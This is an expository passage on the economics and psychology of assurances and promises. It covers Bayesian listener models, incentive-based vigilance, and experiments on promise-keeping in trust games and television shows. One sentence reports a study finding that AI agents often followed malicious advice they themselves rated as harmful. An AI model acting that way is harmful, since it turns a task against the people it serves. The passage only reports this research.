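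Most speakers aren't so single-minded, and the model of Barnett and colleagues allows for this. The listener applies Bayes' rule, using a guess about what the speaker would say in each possible situation. The speaker, on this guess, values a message according to

how well it informs + β × how well it persuades,

where β measures the strength of the wish to persuade. In the Stick Contest every stick is real and equally informative, so only persuasion matters. If *p* is how likely a judge who took a stick at face value would think "longer" to be, then the chance that the contestant shows that stick is proportional to *p* raised to the power β. When β is 0, the contestant picks at random and the judge has no reason for suspicion. As β grows, the contestant becomes more and more likely to show the longest stick. The value that best fitted the experiment was 2.26, at which a contestant is about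 two and a half times as likely to choose a stick with a *p* of 75% as one with a *p* of 50%.

In the experiment, 723 people guessed which stick from a set each contestant would show, then acted as judges. Two-thirds of them (485) had guessed that contestants would show their strongest evidence. When these people saw the weakest favourable stick, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. Among the other 238 people it was 50.1, so the stick had no effect on them.

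The effect thus appeared in the people who expected the speaker to try hardest, as the model predicts. But the experiment didn't control what people expected. Inattentive participants might have guessed the wrong stick and then left the slider near the middle, though the researchers used attention checks and many participants gave sensible reasons for expecting a weaker stick. Another model, in which each listener has a minimum standard and counts anything below it as evidence against the speaker, fitted the data only slightly worse, by much less than the margin of error.

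### "I am honest" as a six-inch stick

A bare assurance is about the weakest argument a seller can give, because any seller can give it. It might also count against the seller. Suppose that in the earlier market of 700 honest and 300 dishonest sellers, 80% of the honest ones and 20% of the dishonest ones have full service records for the car. Half of each group make no effort to persuade the buyer. The others show the records if they have them, and say "I am honest" only if they don't.

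| | Honest sellers | Dishonest sellers | Chance that such a seller is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the records | 280 | 30 | 90% |
| Says only "I am honest" | 70 | 120 | 37% |
| Makes no effort to persuade | 350 | 150 | 70% |

An assurance now lowers the buyer's trust from 70% to 37%, although honest and dishonest sellers are equally keen to persuade and nobody in the example feels guilty. The seller who says "I am honest" is clearly trying to persuade and has found nothing better to offer, whereas a silent seller may have the records and not have thought to mention them.

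This differs from the market with bonds, where an assurance added nothing because buyers could see whether a seller had posted a bond. The example also shares a weakness with other explanations. A seller without records would do better to keep quiet, so the example works only if some sellers don't realize how their words will sound. Barnett and colleagues raise the same question about more sophisticated speakers. They add that when listeners are unsure about a speaker's motives, the speaker may even avoid the strongest argument to seem neutral.

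The explanation makes the testable prediction that an assurance should do more harm when the speaker could easily produce better evidence. A buyer has more reason to hold "I'm honest" against a car dealer with twenty years in the trade, who could offer references, than against a student selling a first car, who has no record as a seller to show.

### What the speaker stands to gain

A listener who knows what a speaker will gain from being believed can use that knowledge more directly. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how a perfectly rational listener would do so. They assume that speakers choose advice to increase a mixture of two gains:

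λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's gain.

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone entirely selfish to 1 for someone entirely selfless.

Suppose somebody will earn a bonus if you sign up for a credit card they recommend, and a bad card would cost you $50. A stranger who gives your interests a weight (λ) of 0.1 and their own a weight of 0.9 gains by recommending a bad card if the bonus is more than about $6, since 0.9 × 6 is more than 0.1 × 50. A friend who cares equally about both of you would need more than $50, and a partner with a λ of 0.8 would need more than $200. Learning of a $10 bonus is therefore a reason to be wary of the stranger's advice but not the friend's.

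*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested a model of this kind on 626 people in the United States. Some rated a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Others were given scenarios about estate agents' commissions or drug companies' payments to doctors. People believed the advice less as the speaker's reward grew, but the reward mattered less when they thought the speaker cared about them. Across the 16 combinations of speaker and reward, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 or higher in every scenario.

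A crude rule, in which people subtract the speaker's reward from the speaker's benevolence, explained the individual answers about as well as the model did. A second experiment with 555 people tested the rule against the model by linking the speaker's reward to the listener's. For example, the speaker and listener would split the credit card bonus equally. People believed the advice more as the bonus grew, as the model predicts, while the crude rule predicts that they would believe it less. So people don't automatically distrust anyone who stands to gain.

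Listeners seem right to consider a speaker's motives. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* by Watson and Morgan describes an online task in which two players answered the same questions. A competitive incentive made dishonest advice more common and made advice less influential.

But this kind of vigilance mostly explains why an assurance fails to help. If the stranger would recommend any card for $1,000, you learn nothing from the recommendation, and your opinion of the card should stay the same. It should fall only if you think that what is good for the stranger is probably bad for you. That may be true of a car sale, where the dealer earns most by selling a bad car at a high price, but neither experiment tested such a conflict.

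The model also implies that the same assurance can be more credible when the speaker has a lot to lose if it is false. "This boat is safe" is more convincing from a seller who will sail in it with you.

### Organisations that protest too much

Organisations have the same problem on a larger scale, because they need the public to regard them as legitimate, meaning roughly that they behave properly and deserve support. Ashforth and Gibbs (1990), in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, argued that organisations which seek this approval may seem manipulative and end up with less of it. They described three ways of going wrong:

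- **The clumsy actor** seems unethical, heavy-handed or insensitive. A mining company might hand out branded toys in a village whose river it has just polluted.
- **The nervous actor** seems dogmatic, intolerant or evasive. A charity might refuse to answer questions about its spending and accuse anyone who asks of attacking its work.
- **The overacting actor** overstates its claims or overreacts to its faults. A bank might cover its lobby with posters about integrity, or dismiss a clerk with great ceremony over a trivial error.

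Ashforth and Gibbs thought such attempts could set off vicious circles. A distrusted organisation has more reason to defend itself, but people are less likely to believe its defence. Their disbelief leads it to make more claims, which they also disbelieve.

Such a circle can end before all trust is lost. Suppose a company issues one extra statement for every two points of public trust it loses, and each statement lowers trust by another point. A scandal that lowers trust by ten points leads to five statements, which lower it by another five points, which lead to two or three more statements, and so on. The losses add up to 20 points and then stop. If each statement lowered trust by three points instead, each round of losses would be bigger than the last, and the company could stop them only by issuing no more statements. Which case applies to a real company depends on how its audience reacts,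 and the theory doesn't determine that.

The account is largely conceptual, and the evidence covers its steps separately. Economics professors at universities without doctoral programmes used their titles more, which fits the idea that a greater need for approval leads to more claims. Arizona restaurants fit it less well, since those with poor hygiene grades were the least willing to post them, though a restaurant can't post an A it hasn't earned. The vaccine experiments are the most relevant to the audience's side of the circle, since a flat denial did worse than a mild one only when it came from the less trusted source. The boastful coffee advertisement looks like overacting, although users didn't know the company and so had no prior reason to distrust it.

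None of these studies followed an organisation through a whole circle. To do that, researchers would have to track how much people trust it, how often it defends itself, and how each defence affects their trust, while allowing for the bad news that prompted the defence. Otherwise they might blame the press releases for damage done by the scandal. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems have since applied the persuasion knowledge model to "washing", as in greenwashing, and argue that a company's messages start to harm it once customers suspect it of washing. But their argument is also conceptual, and it is difficult to predict when customers will become suspicious.

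### When listeners miss the motive

Many of the experiments made the motive obvious. Judges in the Stick Contest knew what each contestant wanted, and people rating credit cards read the exact size of the bonus. In the experiment with shared bonuses, the researchers explained how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 people who didn't understand. This is good evidence that people can reason about motives, but a customer in a showroom has to think of the motive without being told.

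Even obvious motives don't always make people sceptical. Chief executives presumably know why subordinates might praise them. Yet *Set up for a Fall*, which draws on surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007, found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were less likely to change a failing strategy. Flattery has an advantage over an assurance, though, because people would rather believe that their own judgement is excellent than that the speaker's is.

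Some people also neglect outside pressures more than others do. *Correspondence Bias* introduced a questionnaire to measure this tendency and found that people's scores predicted, among other things, whether they believed coerced confessions. Someone who believes a coerced confession will probably also make too little allowance for a salesman's commission. Recognizing that advice is harmful may not be enough to stop someone from following it, either. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents often followed malicious advice even though, when asked, they rated the advised actions as harmful on average.

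Suspicion also depends on how distracted people are. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani reported in 2000 that people busy keeping up a conversation with a salesperson were less likely than onlookers to suspect an ulterior motive, and considered the salesperson more sincere. The difference disappeared when the motive was easy to see. This may help explain why the people who bet on the television sellers were so sure that boasting would fail, since they were onlookers who only had to compare the four.

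If an assurance lowers trust because listeners work out the speaker's motive, a buyer busy checking the tyres should hold it against the seller less than one who has time to think. Gruenfeld and Wyer's experiments with headlines suggested the opposite, because readers stopped being suspicious of needless denials when the researchers asked them to consider the implications. An experiment could help show whether listeners react to the oddness of the remark or to the motive behind it by giving the same assurance to busy and unhurried buyers and leaving it out for others.

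## The view that giving one's word makes one more reliable

A seller who tells a buyer "I'll fit new tyres before you collect the car" may become more likely to fit them because they said so. Many people feel bad about breaking their word or letting others down, so a promise can bind them even when nobody will punish a breach. This view differs from the other four, which treat a speaker's reliability as settled before they say anything. It also seriously challenges the idea that an assurance is empty unless the speaker gives something up to make it, because a speaker who gave up nothing may still have a reason to keep their word.

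Suppose a buyer pays in advance for a car with worn tyres. New tyres would cost the seller 4, and nobody can make the seller fit them once the buyer has paid. Half of all sellers are scrupulous, and breaking a promise would feel as bad to them as losing 6. To the rest, it would feel only as bad as losing 1. Neither kind minds leaving the old tyres on if they made no promise.

| | Saves by leaving the old tyres on | Cost of breaking a promise | Fits new tyres after promising | Fits new tyres without promising |
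|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous seller | 4 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Other seller | 4 | 1 | No | No |

A promise therefore raises the chance of new tyres from zero to 50%. If a sale is worth 10 to any seller, and buyers pay only when the chance of new tyres is at least 40%, every seller will promise, because a seller who doesn't makes no sale. Scrupulous sellers then get 10 − 4 = 6 and the others get 10 − 1 = 9.

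Because every seller makes the promise, the buyer learns no more from it about which kind of seller this is than from "I am honest" when every seller said that. But buyers are right to rely on the promise, because it changes what half of the sellers do. It would no longer have this effect if tyres cost 7, because even scrupulous sellers would rather break their word.

### Binding and selection

People who promise can also be more reliable without the promise having any effect on them. Suppose half of all sellers always fit new tyres, out of pride in their work, and the other half never do. If 80% of the proud sellers promise new tyres and 20% of the others do, then 80% of the sellers who promise will fit them, compared with 20% of those who don't promise. Buyers can use the promise to pick out the proud sellers, but it hasn't changed anyone's behaviour, so the difference in reliability comes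 from selection rather than binding.

A promise can be useful to a buyer in either market, but it makes sellers more reliable only in the first, where it binds them. A researcher could tell the two markets apart by stopping everyone from promising. The share of sellers who fit new tyres would then fall from 50% to zero in the first market and stay at 50% in the second.

In real markets, a dislike of breaking promises may lead some sellers to keep their word and others to avoid giving it. For example, a seller who dislikes breaking promises and doesn't intend to buy tyres may refuse to promise them.

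### Promises in a trust game

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested the effect of promises on students in Santa Barbara. A receiver first chose whether to trust a sender or opt out. If the receiver opted out, each got $5. A trusted sender could keep $14 and leave the receiver nothing, or keep $10 and roll a die, which gave the receiver $12 unless it came up 1. Rolling cost the sender $4 and gave the receiver $10 on average.

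The players were anonymous and played only once. Because a roll could also pay the receiver nothing, a receiver who got nothing couldn't tell whether the sender had rolled. A selfish sender would never roll, and a receiver who expected this would opt out, although both would do better if the receiver opted in and the sender rolled.

In some sessions, senders could first write the receiver any anonymous message on a sheet of paper. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which opting out paid each player $7, which made trusting less attractive.

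| | $5 for opting out, no messages | $5 for opting out, messages | $7 for opting out, no messages | $7 for opting out, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers who trusted | 56% | 74% | 23% | 47% |
| Senders who rolled | 44% | 67% | 25% | 49% |
| Pairs in which both happened | 20% | 50% | 8% | 31% |

Of the 91 senders who could write, 48 said they intended to roll, which Charness and Dufwenberg counted as a promise whether or not the message included the word "promise". Of these 48, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the other senders. Receivers trusted 79% of the senders who promised and 37% of those who didn't. They were right to distinguish, since trusting a sender was worth about $7.90 on average if the sender had promised and about $3.30 if not.

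Selection alone can't easily explain these results. Of the 91 senders who could write, 52 rolled, including 38 who had promised. If promises had merely shown who was reliable, only about 31 would have rolled, because 34% of senders rolled without messages. Contact between the players doesn't seem to explain the increase either, because senders rolled no more often when the receivers did the writing (39%, compared with 44% without messages).

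The senders may still have cared what the experimenters thought of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to remove that concern. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so concern for the experimenters' opinion probably doesn't explain why the senders kept their promises.

### Guilt or a preference for keeping one's word

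Charness and Dufwenberg explained their results by guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than those others expected. Let *p* be how likely the sender thinks the receiver considered a roll to be. The sender then believes that the receiver expected about 10*p* dollars. Not rolling leaves the receiver with nothing, so it causes guilt worth

*g* × 10*p*,

where *g* measures how prone the sender is to guilt. The sender rolls if this is more than the $4 that rolling costs. If *g* is 0.6, a sender who puts *p* at 50% feels guilt worth only $3 and keeps the money. If a promise raises *p* to 80%, the guilt is worth $4.80 and the sender rolls. A promise therefore binds on this account only if the speaker thinks the listener believed it.

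In every version of the experiment, senders who rolled gave higher estimates of how strongly receivers had expected a roll than senders who didn't. When senders could write and opting out paid $5, for example, the average estimates were 73% and 45%. But senders made these estimates after choosing, and Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that someone who has decided to roll may assume the receiver expected it.

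In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two explanations by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if they got the choice. Chance then decided which of the two would choose. Half of the choosers got a new partner and could read what someone else had promised that person. The partners didn't know about the switch, so they expected as much as before. If choosers cared only about expectations, they should have honoured a stranger's promise as readily as their own.

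In Vanberg's experiment, choosers could roll a die, which was the option that favored their partner. They rolled 73% of the time for a partner to whom they had made a promise, but only 54% of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. They thought both kinds of partner expected about the same from them. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

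In *Promises and Partner-Switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) used the same switch in the original trust game with 226 students in Rome and got the opposite result. The table compares how often people rolled in the two cities.

| | Jena | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Had promised, same partner | 73% | 74% |
| Had promised, new partner with someone else's promise | 54% | 70% |
| Had promised, new partner without a promise | 52% | 59% |
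| Had not promised, same partner | 52% | 29% |
| Had not promised, new partner with someone else's promise | 54% | 31% |
| Had not promised, new partner without a promise | 56% | 39% |

In Rome, people who had promised treated a new partner almost as well as the original one if somebody had promised the new partner a roll, and less well if nobody had, which fits guilt aversion. The Rome results also show clearer signs of selection than the Jena results. People in Rome who had promised were kinder to new partners than people who hadn't (70% against 31% when the new partner had received a promise), but Jena showed no such difference.

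Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the Jena students, who wrote back and forth before knowing who would choose, had in effect agreed that each would roll if the other would. The Rome senders made one-sided promises, which are closer to what a seller offers a buyer. The two groups of students may also have had different habits. But the Jena result doesn't seem to be a fluke, since Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Promises, expectations & causation*, had already found support for Vanberg's explanation in an experiment similar to his.

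### Several motives at once

The two motives can also work together. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) let chance decide whether a sender could share any money, with a probability of either five in six or one in six. Both players knew the probability, so receivers had reason to expect more when it was high. The 280 students decided what they would give in each case if it turned out that they could share.

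Senders who had promised to share gave an average of $7.08 out of a possible $12 when the receiver had reason to expect a lot, and $6.48 when the receiver didn't. The promise was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the receiver's expectations. Among senders who hadn't promised, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people feel responsible mainly for expectations they have encouraged. But senders chose whether to promise, and those who did may also be the kind of people who worry about disappointing others.

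Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, removed this selection by deciding at random who had promised. About 700 people imagined telling a seller that they would buy a product for $100 after a trip, and then finding it elsewhere for $85. They had either promised to buy it or said that they planned to but couldn't promise. They also learned how sure the seller was that they would buy, and rated how likely they were to buy from that seller.

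| How sure the seller was | Average likelihood of buying after a promise | Average likelihood of buying after stating only a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sure they wouldn't buy | 37% | 10% |
| Thought it 50:50 | 50% | 21% |
| Sure they would buy | 67% | 30% |

When the seller didn't expect people to buy, a promise still made them 27 percentage points more likely to do so, which suggests a preference for keeping one's word. The seller's confidence that they would buy raised the likelihood by 20 points without a promise, which suggests a dislike of letting people down. That confidence raised the likelihood by 30 points with a promise, so promising also seems to make people more sensitive to expectations.

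The seller was imaginary, so loyalty didn't actually cost anyone $15, and the percentages are probably too high. The gap between the columns may also overstate the effect of a promise, because someone who says "I can't promise" has openly kept the right to change their mind. The random assignment still makes this some of the best evidence that making a promise binds people to keep it.

### Evidence for selection

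Two researchers at Tilburg changed their minds about whether promises bind people after running a test that separates binding from selection. They used the original trust game but delivered only half of the senders' messages, and told senders whether theirs had arrived. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, reported that senders who had written a promise chose to roll, the cooperative option, more often than other senders, even when the receiver never saw the promise. They took this as evidence that people feel bound by what they have written.

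Ismayilov and Potters then ran sessions in which senders could write about sport or the weather but not about the game, so nobody could promise. According to Ismayilov (2015), in *Essays on Promises, Trust and Disclosure*, 49% of these senders rolled (the cooperative choice), compared with 39% of those who were free to promise. Ismayilov and Potters (2015), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, therefore concluded that promises don't make people trustworthy, and that cooperative people are just more likely to send them.

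Receivers in Tilburg trusted 74% of the senders whose promises they read, and 47% of those who sent something else. But only 54% of the senders whose promises arrived actually rolled, so trusting a promise was worth about €5.40, hardly more than the €5 receivers got for opting out.

This evidence against binding is weaker than it seems. Only 43 senders took part in the sessions without promises, and only 21 of them had their messages delivered, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Ismayilov also points out that being free to promise might make people who promise more reliable and people who don't less so, leaving the average unchanged. However, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) found in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* that promises given on request, which nearly everyone gave, were no more reliable than volunteered ones.

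The Tilburg result is a good reason not to attribute the whole difference between 79% and 33% in Santa Barbara to binding, but a weaker reason to doubt that binding exists. Selection can't explain why people in Jena kept promises to their own partners but treated strangers no better than people who had promised nothing did, or why a promise mattered when researchers assigned it at random.

### From promises to claims of character

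Unlike "I will choose to share," the message "I am a trustworthy person" doesn't name an act, so a sender who writes it and then keeps the money can decide that they are trustworthy on the whole, or that a game doesn't count.

In the tyre example, suppose a scrupulous seller has said only "I'm honest". Leaving the old tyres on might feel only a third as bad as breaking a promise, like losing 2 instead of 6. That is less than the 4 the seller saves, so the seller leaves them on, just as they would have without the assurance.

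Guilt aversion gives assurances of character a better chance of making the speaker more reliable, because the speaker only has to think that the listener now expects more. But on this account, an assurance that lowers credibility could also make the speaker less trustworthy. A sender whose *g* is 0.6 rolls only if they put *p* above two-thirds. If the sender notices that "I am a trustworthy person" has made the receiver wary, and *p* falls from 70% to 60%, the sender will keep the money.

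The experiments support part of the distinction between promises and vaguer talk. Ederer and Stremitzer's senders gave 56% of the maximum on average if they had promised, and 38% if they had sent a message without a promise, the same as if they had sent nothing. In Santa Barbara, when opting out paid $5, half of the 14 senders who wrote something other than a promise rolled, close to the 44% who rolled without messages. The senders chose what to write, so these comparisons are subject to selection effects.

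The 14 messages also don't test claims of character. They wished the receiver luck, urged them to take a risk or, in one case, complained about having to do laundry. None simply claimed that the sender was honest. The closest thing to an assurance came from a sender who wrote about not lying, then promised to roll and did. It is hardly surprising that friendly chat binds nobody, but "I am a trustworthy person" might do more because it at least brings up how the speaker will behave.

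Promising a specific act may not be enough to make someone more reliable either. Ederer and Stremitzer note that Charness and Dufwenberg found only small effects in 2010 when senders used ready-made promises instead of writing their own. If people feel less bound by words they didn't choose, they should feel little obligation after using a stock phrase such as "you can trust me".

A direct test would randomly assign senders to write "I will share", "I am a trustworthy person" or nothing about themselves, and then compare what they do with the money. None of these experiments did this. "I would never cheat you" would also be worth including, since it falls between the first two statements.

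## Does it matter that nobody asked?

If a buyer asks "Can I trust you?" and the seller says yes, the buyer doesn't need to wonder why the seller said it. A seller who says the same thing unasked has chosen to, and on three of the five views, that choice is a warning that the seller may need to be believed, have a doubt to answer, or be trying too hard. On those views, a volunteered assurance should leave the seller less credible than a requested one would.

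Assuming that people dislike lying leads to the opposite prediction. A dishonest seller who dislikes lying can keep quiet as long as nobody asks. Once the buyer asks, silence looks like a confession, so the seller lies. Volunteered assurances would then come mostly from people who mean them, while requested ones would come from everybody.

The best evidence comes from promises, because researchers can see whether people kept them.

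### Promises on Dutch television

In 2002 a Dutch game show ended each episode with two players deciding separately whether to share or grab a sum of money. If both shared, each got half. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The median prize was €1,683, more than a typical month's take-home pay of about €1,200. Before deciding, each player made a short speech to the other. Some promised to share, while others talked about what they would do with the money or said sharing was good. The presenter asked some of those who hadn't promised whether they would share.

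Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010) found in *Promises and cooperation* that players who volunteered a promise were 50 percentage points more likely to share than those who didn't. Promises made in answer to the presenter did not predict whether a player would share. The article reports that 40% of players volunteered a promise, but *A Public Dilemma* (2006), an earlier version, counts 45 of the 138 players, or 33%. The table uses the 2006 count and the sharing rates that the same researchers published in 2012.

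| What the player said | Players | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered a promise | 45 | 73% |
| Promised when the presenter asked | 19 | 26% |
| Made no promise | 74 | 28% |

By these figures, about 56% of the players who shared had volunteered a promise, compared with 15% of those who grabbed, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.7. Someone who knew only that 43% of players shared should have raised their estimate of the chance that a player would share to 73% if the player volunteered a promise, and lowered it to 28% if not.

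The presenter's question produced no such difference, because 19 of the 20 players he asked said yes. He told the researchers that he decided whether to ask mainly by how much time was left in the programme, and the players he asked resembled the others who hadn't volunteered a promise. The comparison between 26% and 28% is therefore close to an experiment on whether a requested promise binds people, and it gives no sign that it does. But with only 19 players, the comparison could have missed an effect of nearly 30 points in either direction.

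Belot and colleagues conclude that people "do not want to volunteer lies" but may not mind lying when they feel compelled to. A grabber's lie cost the other player no money, because anyone facing a grabber would get nothing whatever they chose. Grabbers may still have disliked lying on television, or disappointing somebody they had encouraged.

However, the gap between 73% and 26% exaggerates the difference that asking makes, because the presenter asked only players who had already passed up the chance to promise. If he had asked everyone before the speeches, nearly all would presumably have said yes, including the 45 who volunteered a promise. If answering didn't change what they did, about 43% of those who said yes would have shared.

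### Did anyone believe the promises?

Players were an estimated eight percentage points more likely to share with somebody who had volunteered a promise, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that they disbelieved the promise, because a believable promise gave a selfish player more reason to grab and a fair-minded one more reason to share. If the other player grabbed, a player would get nothing either way, but if the other shared, grabbing would win the whole prize instead of half, a gain of about €840 at the median.

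This may also explain why a third of the players who shared never promised to. Belot and colleagues suggest that some didn't realise a promise could help them, and that others may have worried that a promise would tempt their opponent to grab.

To measure belief more directly, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students. The observers estimated each player's chance of sharing before and after the speeches and earned more for accurate answers. A volunteered promise raised their estimates by about five points compared with no promise. The actual difference in sharing was in the same direction but about nine times as large. Requested promises made no significant difference to their estimates overall, so the observers seem to have given a little more weight to unrequested promises.

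The observers couldn't tell which volunteered promises were false. When the presenter had asked, their estimates rose from 43% to 53% for truthful players and fell from 56% to 52% for liars. The researchers call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who surprises suspects with one last question. It is weak evidence that surprise questions expose liars, because only about five of the players who answered were telling the truth. The observers also ended up with almost the same estimate for both groups. They had started too pessimistic about the truthful players, and throughout the study low estimates tended to rise and high ones to fall.

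### When the listener does the asking

Car buyers who want an assurance usually have to ask for it themselves. Ismayilov and Potters studied this in Amsterdam with the trust game from Santa Barbara, in which a sender who rolled the die gave the receiver €10 on average. In some sessions, the receiver could write to the sender first. Of these 84 receivers, 61 asked the sender for a promise or simply asked them to roll, and 58 of those 61 senders promised. In other sessions, only senders could write, and 21 of 30 promised without being asked.

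| | Promises | Receivers who trusted the promise | Senders who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver asked | 58 | 86% | 50% |
| The receiver could have asked but didn't | 14 | 50% | 43% |
| The receiver couldn't write | 21 | 67% | 57% |

Receivers were more likely to trust promises they had asked for, but senders kept those promises about as often as volunteered ones. When half of senders roll, a receiver who trusts one earns €5 on average, the same as for opting out. So the receivers who asked gained nothing, on average, from their extra trust.

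Asking may not have caused that trust. Receivers who were already inclined to trust the sender had more reason to ask, while sceptical ones may not have bothered. To avoid this problem, we can compare all the receivers who could write with all those who couldn't. That difference was smaller (70% trusted, against 60%) and could easily be due to chance.

The senders' behaviour is also hard to explain by guilt aversion. Senders correctly guessed that receivers who had asked for a promise expected more of them, so they should have felt guiltier about keeping the money, but they were no more likely to roll. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that being asked may make people feel slightly less responsible for the expectations they raise, which would cancel the effect. Their test of this explanation found a difference in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant.

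A simpler explanation is that asking led reluctant senders to promise too, without changing who rolled. When receivers couldn't write, half of all senders rolled, including 57% of those who promised and 33% of those who didn't. When receivers asked, nearly every sender promised, and half of those who promised rolled. If this explanation is right, a receiver who asks loses the chance to find out who would have promised anyway.

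That loss can matter. Nine senders made no promise when the receiver could have asked but didn't, and only one of them rolled. Still, asking isn't necessarily a mistake. Senders rolled for 49% of the receivers who asked and 30% of those who didn't, but the difference was too uncertain to settle the question.

### Ready-made and compulsory promises

A request can also be unspoken, such as a form with a box to tick. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) gave each of the 48 senders in their trust game two sheets of paper, one blank and one with the words "I promise to choose Roll". The sender had to pass one to the receiver.

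| | No messages | Ready-made promise or blank sheet | Senders wrote their own message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers who trusted | 56% | 52% | 74% |
| Senders who rolled | 44% | 58% | 67% |

The printed promise did not increase trust. Senders' behaviour fell between that seen in the other two conditions, so the promise may have influenced some of them. If people disliked lying regardless of the wording, a printed promise should have affected their behaviour as much as a handwritten one. Guilt aversion could explain a difference if senders expected receivers to ignore the printed sheet.

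But the instructions changed along with the wording. Those for the printed promise stated that it was not binding, while the original ones left the experimenters to explain this if anybody asked. In 2008 the researchers thought the experiment mainly supported guilt aversion, but in *Bare promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2010) they reported only limited support for either explanation.

In a much larger experiment, people kept ready-made promises fairly often, whether or not they had to make them. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, recruited 3,003 people online for a five-player centipede game, in which players decide one after another whether to end the game or let it continue. Whoever chose "take" ended the game and received 10 points if they were first in line, 20 if second, and so on up to 50, while the others got 5 each.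 If all five chose "pass", each got 30, so the fifth player gave up 20 points by passing.

Every player except the first could send a message to the player just before them. In one condition, they had to promise either to pass or to take. In a second, they could also say nothing. In a third, they lost 5 points for sending any message.

| | No messages | Compulsory | Voluntary | Paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
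| Promised to pass | – | 81% | 60% | 27% |
| Kept that promise | – | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| Passed after saying nothing | – | – | 39% | 52% |
| All players who passed | 61% | 69% | 64% | 60% |

Casal and colleagues predicted that a promise would carry more weight if the sender could have stayed silent, and more still if the sender had paid to make it. Neither prediction held. In every condition, players expected senders who promised to pass to be honest about two-thirds of the time, and they responded to the promises in much the same way. Honest and dishonest senders paid the same fee, so the fee alone didn't distinguish them.

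Silence was a weaker sign that a player wouldn't cooperate when messages cost points. Of the silent players, 39% passed when messages were free and 52% passed when they cost points, presumably because some cooperative players stayed silent to save their points. Similarly, a buyer can infer less from a seller's silence if the seller had a harmless reason not to speak.

Compulsory promises were more reliable here than the promises made to the Dutch presenter. One reason may be that players could more easily admit they would take, as about 19% did, because they were telling an anonymous stranger rather than a television audience. Even so, compulsion led many people to promise who would otherwise have kept quiet. If they had then behaved like the silent players in the voluntary condition, people would have kept only about 70% of compulsory promises, rather than 78%. Casal and colleagues suggest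 that having to take a position made people want to live up to it, or led them to see cooperation as the proper way to play.

More players passed when promises were compulsory than when nobody could send messages, a statistically significant difference. Compulsory promises also led voluntary ones by five points, but the researchers don't report that difference as significant, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring people to promise works better than letting them choose.

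### Words that leave a way out

People who dislike lying but mean to defect have options other than a flat lie or silence. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) studied conversations on the British show *Golden Balls*, which ended with a choice much like the Dutch one. Two contestants talked briefly, then each chose to split or steal a prize that averaged about £13,500. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, the study covered 284 episodes, and more than 83% of the conversations included a statement about intending to split. Forty-eight percent of the contestants stole.

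When almost everybody talks about splitting, the fact that a contestant mentions it gives little away. Turmunkh and colleagues therefore sorted the statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. These invented examples illustrate the four kinds:

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will split." | "I'll split if you will." |
| Implicit | "I'm not a greedy person." | "If we trust each other, we'll both go home happy." |

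Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. The researchers attribute this to such statements being malleable, meaning the speaker can later interpret them as true. Someone who said "I'll split if you will" and then stole can claim to have doubted the other contestant, but someone who said "I will split" doesn't have that excuse, even in private.

Suppose a flat promise makes the other contestant 10 percentage points more likely to split, and a vague remark makes them 6 points more likely. A contestant who plans to steal could win the whole £13,500, so the promise is worth £1,350 to them and the remark £810. If telling a flat lie feels as bad as losing £1,000, and misleading with a vague remark feels as bad as losing £200, they gain more from the remark (£610) than from the promise (£350).

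| | Flat promise | Vague remark |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant who will steal | £1,350 − £1,000 = £350 | £810 − £200 = £610 |
| Contestant who will split | £675 | £405 |

A contestant who means to split can win only half the prize but has no lie to feel bad about, so they prefer to promise outright. A careful listener can then learn something from the wording. Once listeners do this, a vague remark will be less useful to a contestant who means to steal, but avoiding the subject would stand out because nearly everybody mentions splitting.

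Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found that contestants who made explicit, unconditional promises stole less often. Because they studied 430 contestants from the same show and classified promises the same way, their finding is a check on the earlier result rather than independent evidence for it. They then showed clips of the conversations to 615 people and asked them to predict what the contestants would do. The viewers were right about 54% of the time, little better than chance, and learning the outcome after each clip didn't help them. A computer model that used the contestants' words, voices and faces was right 66% of the time, so the viewers were missing useful clues, though not necessarily in the wording.

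### When nobody expects the subject to come up

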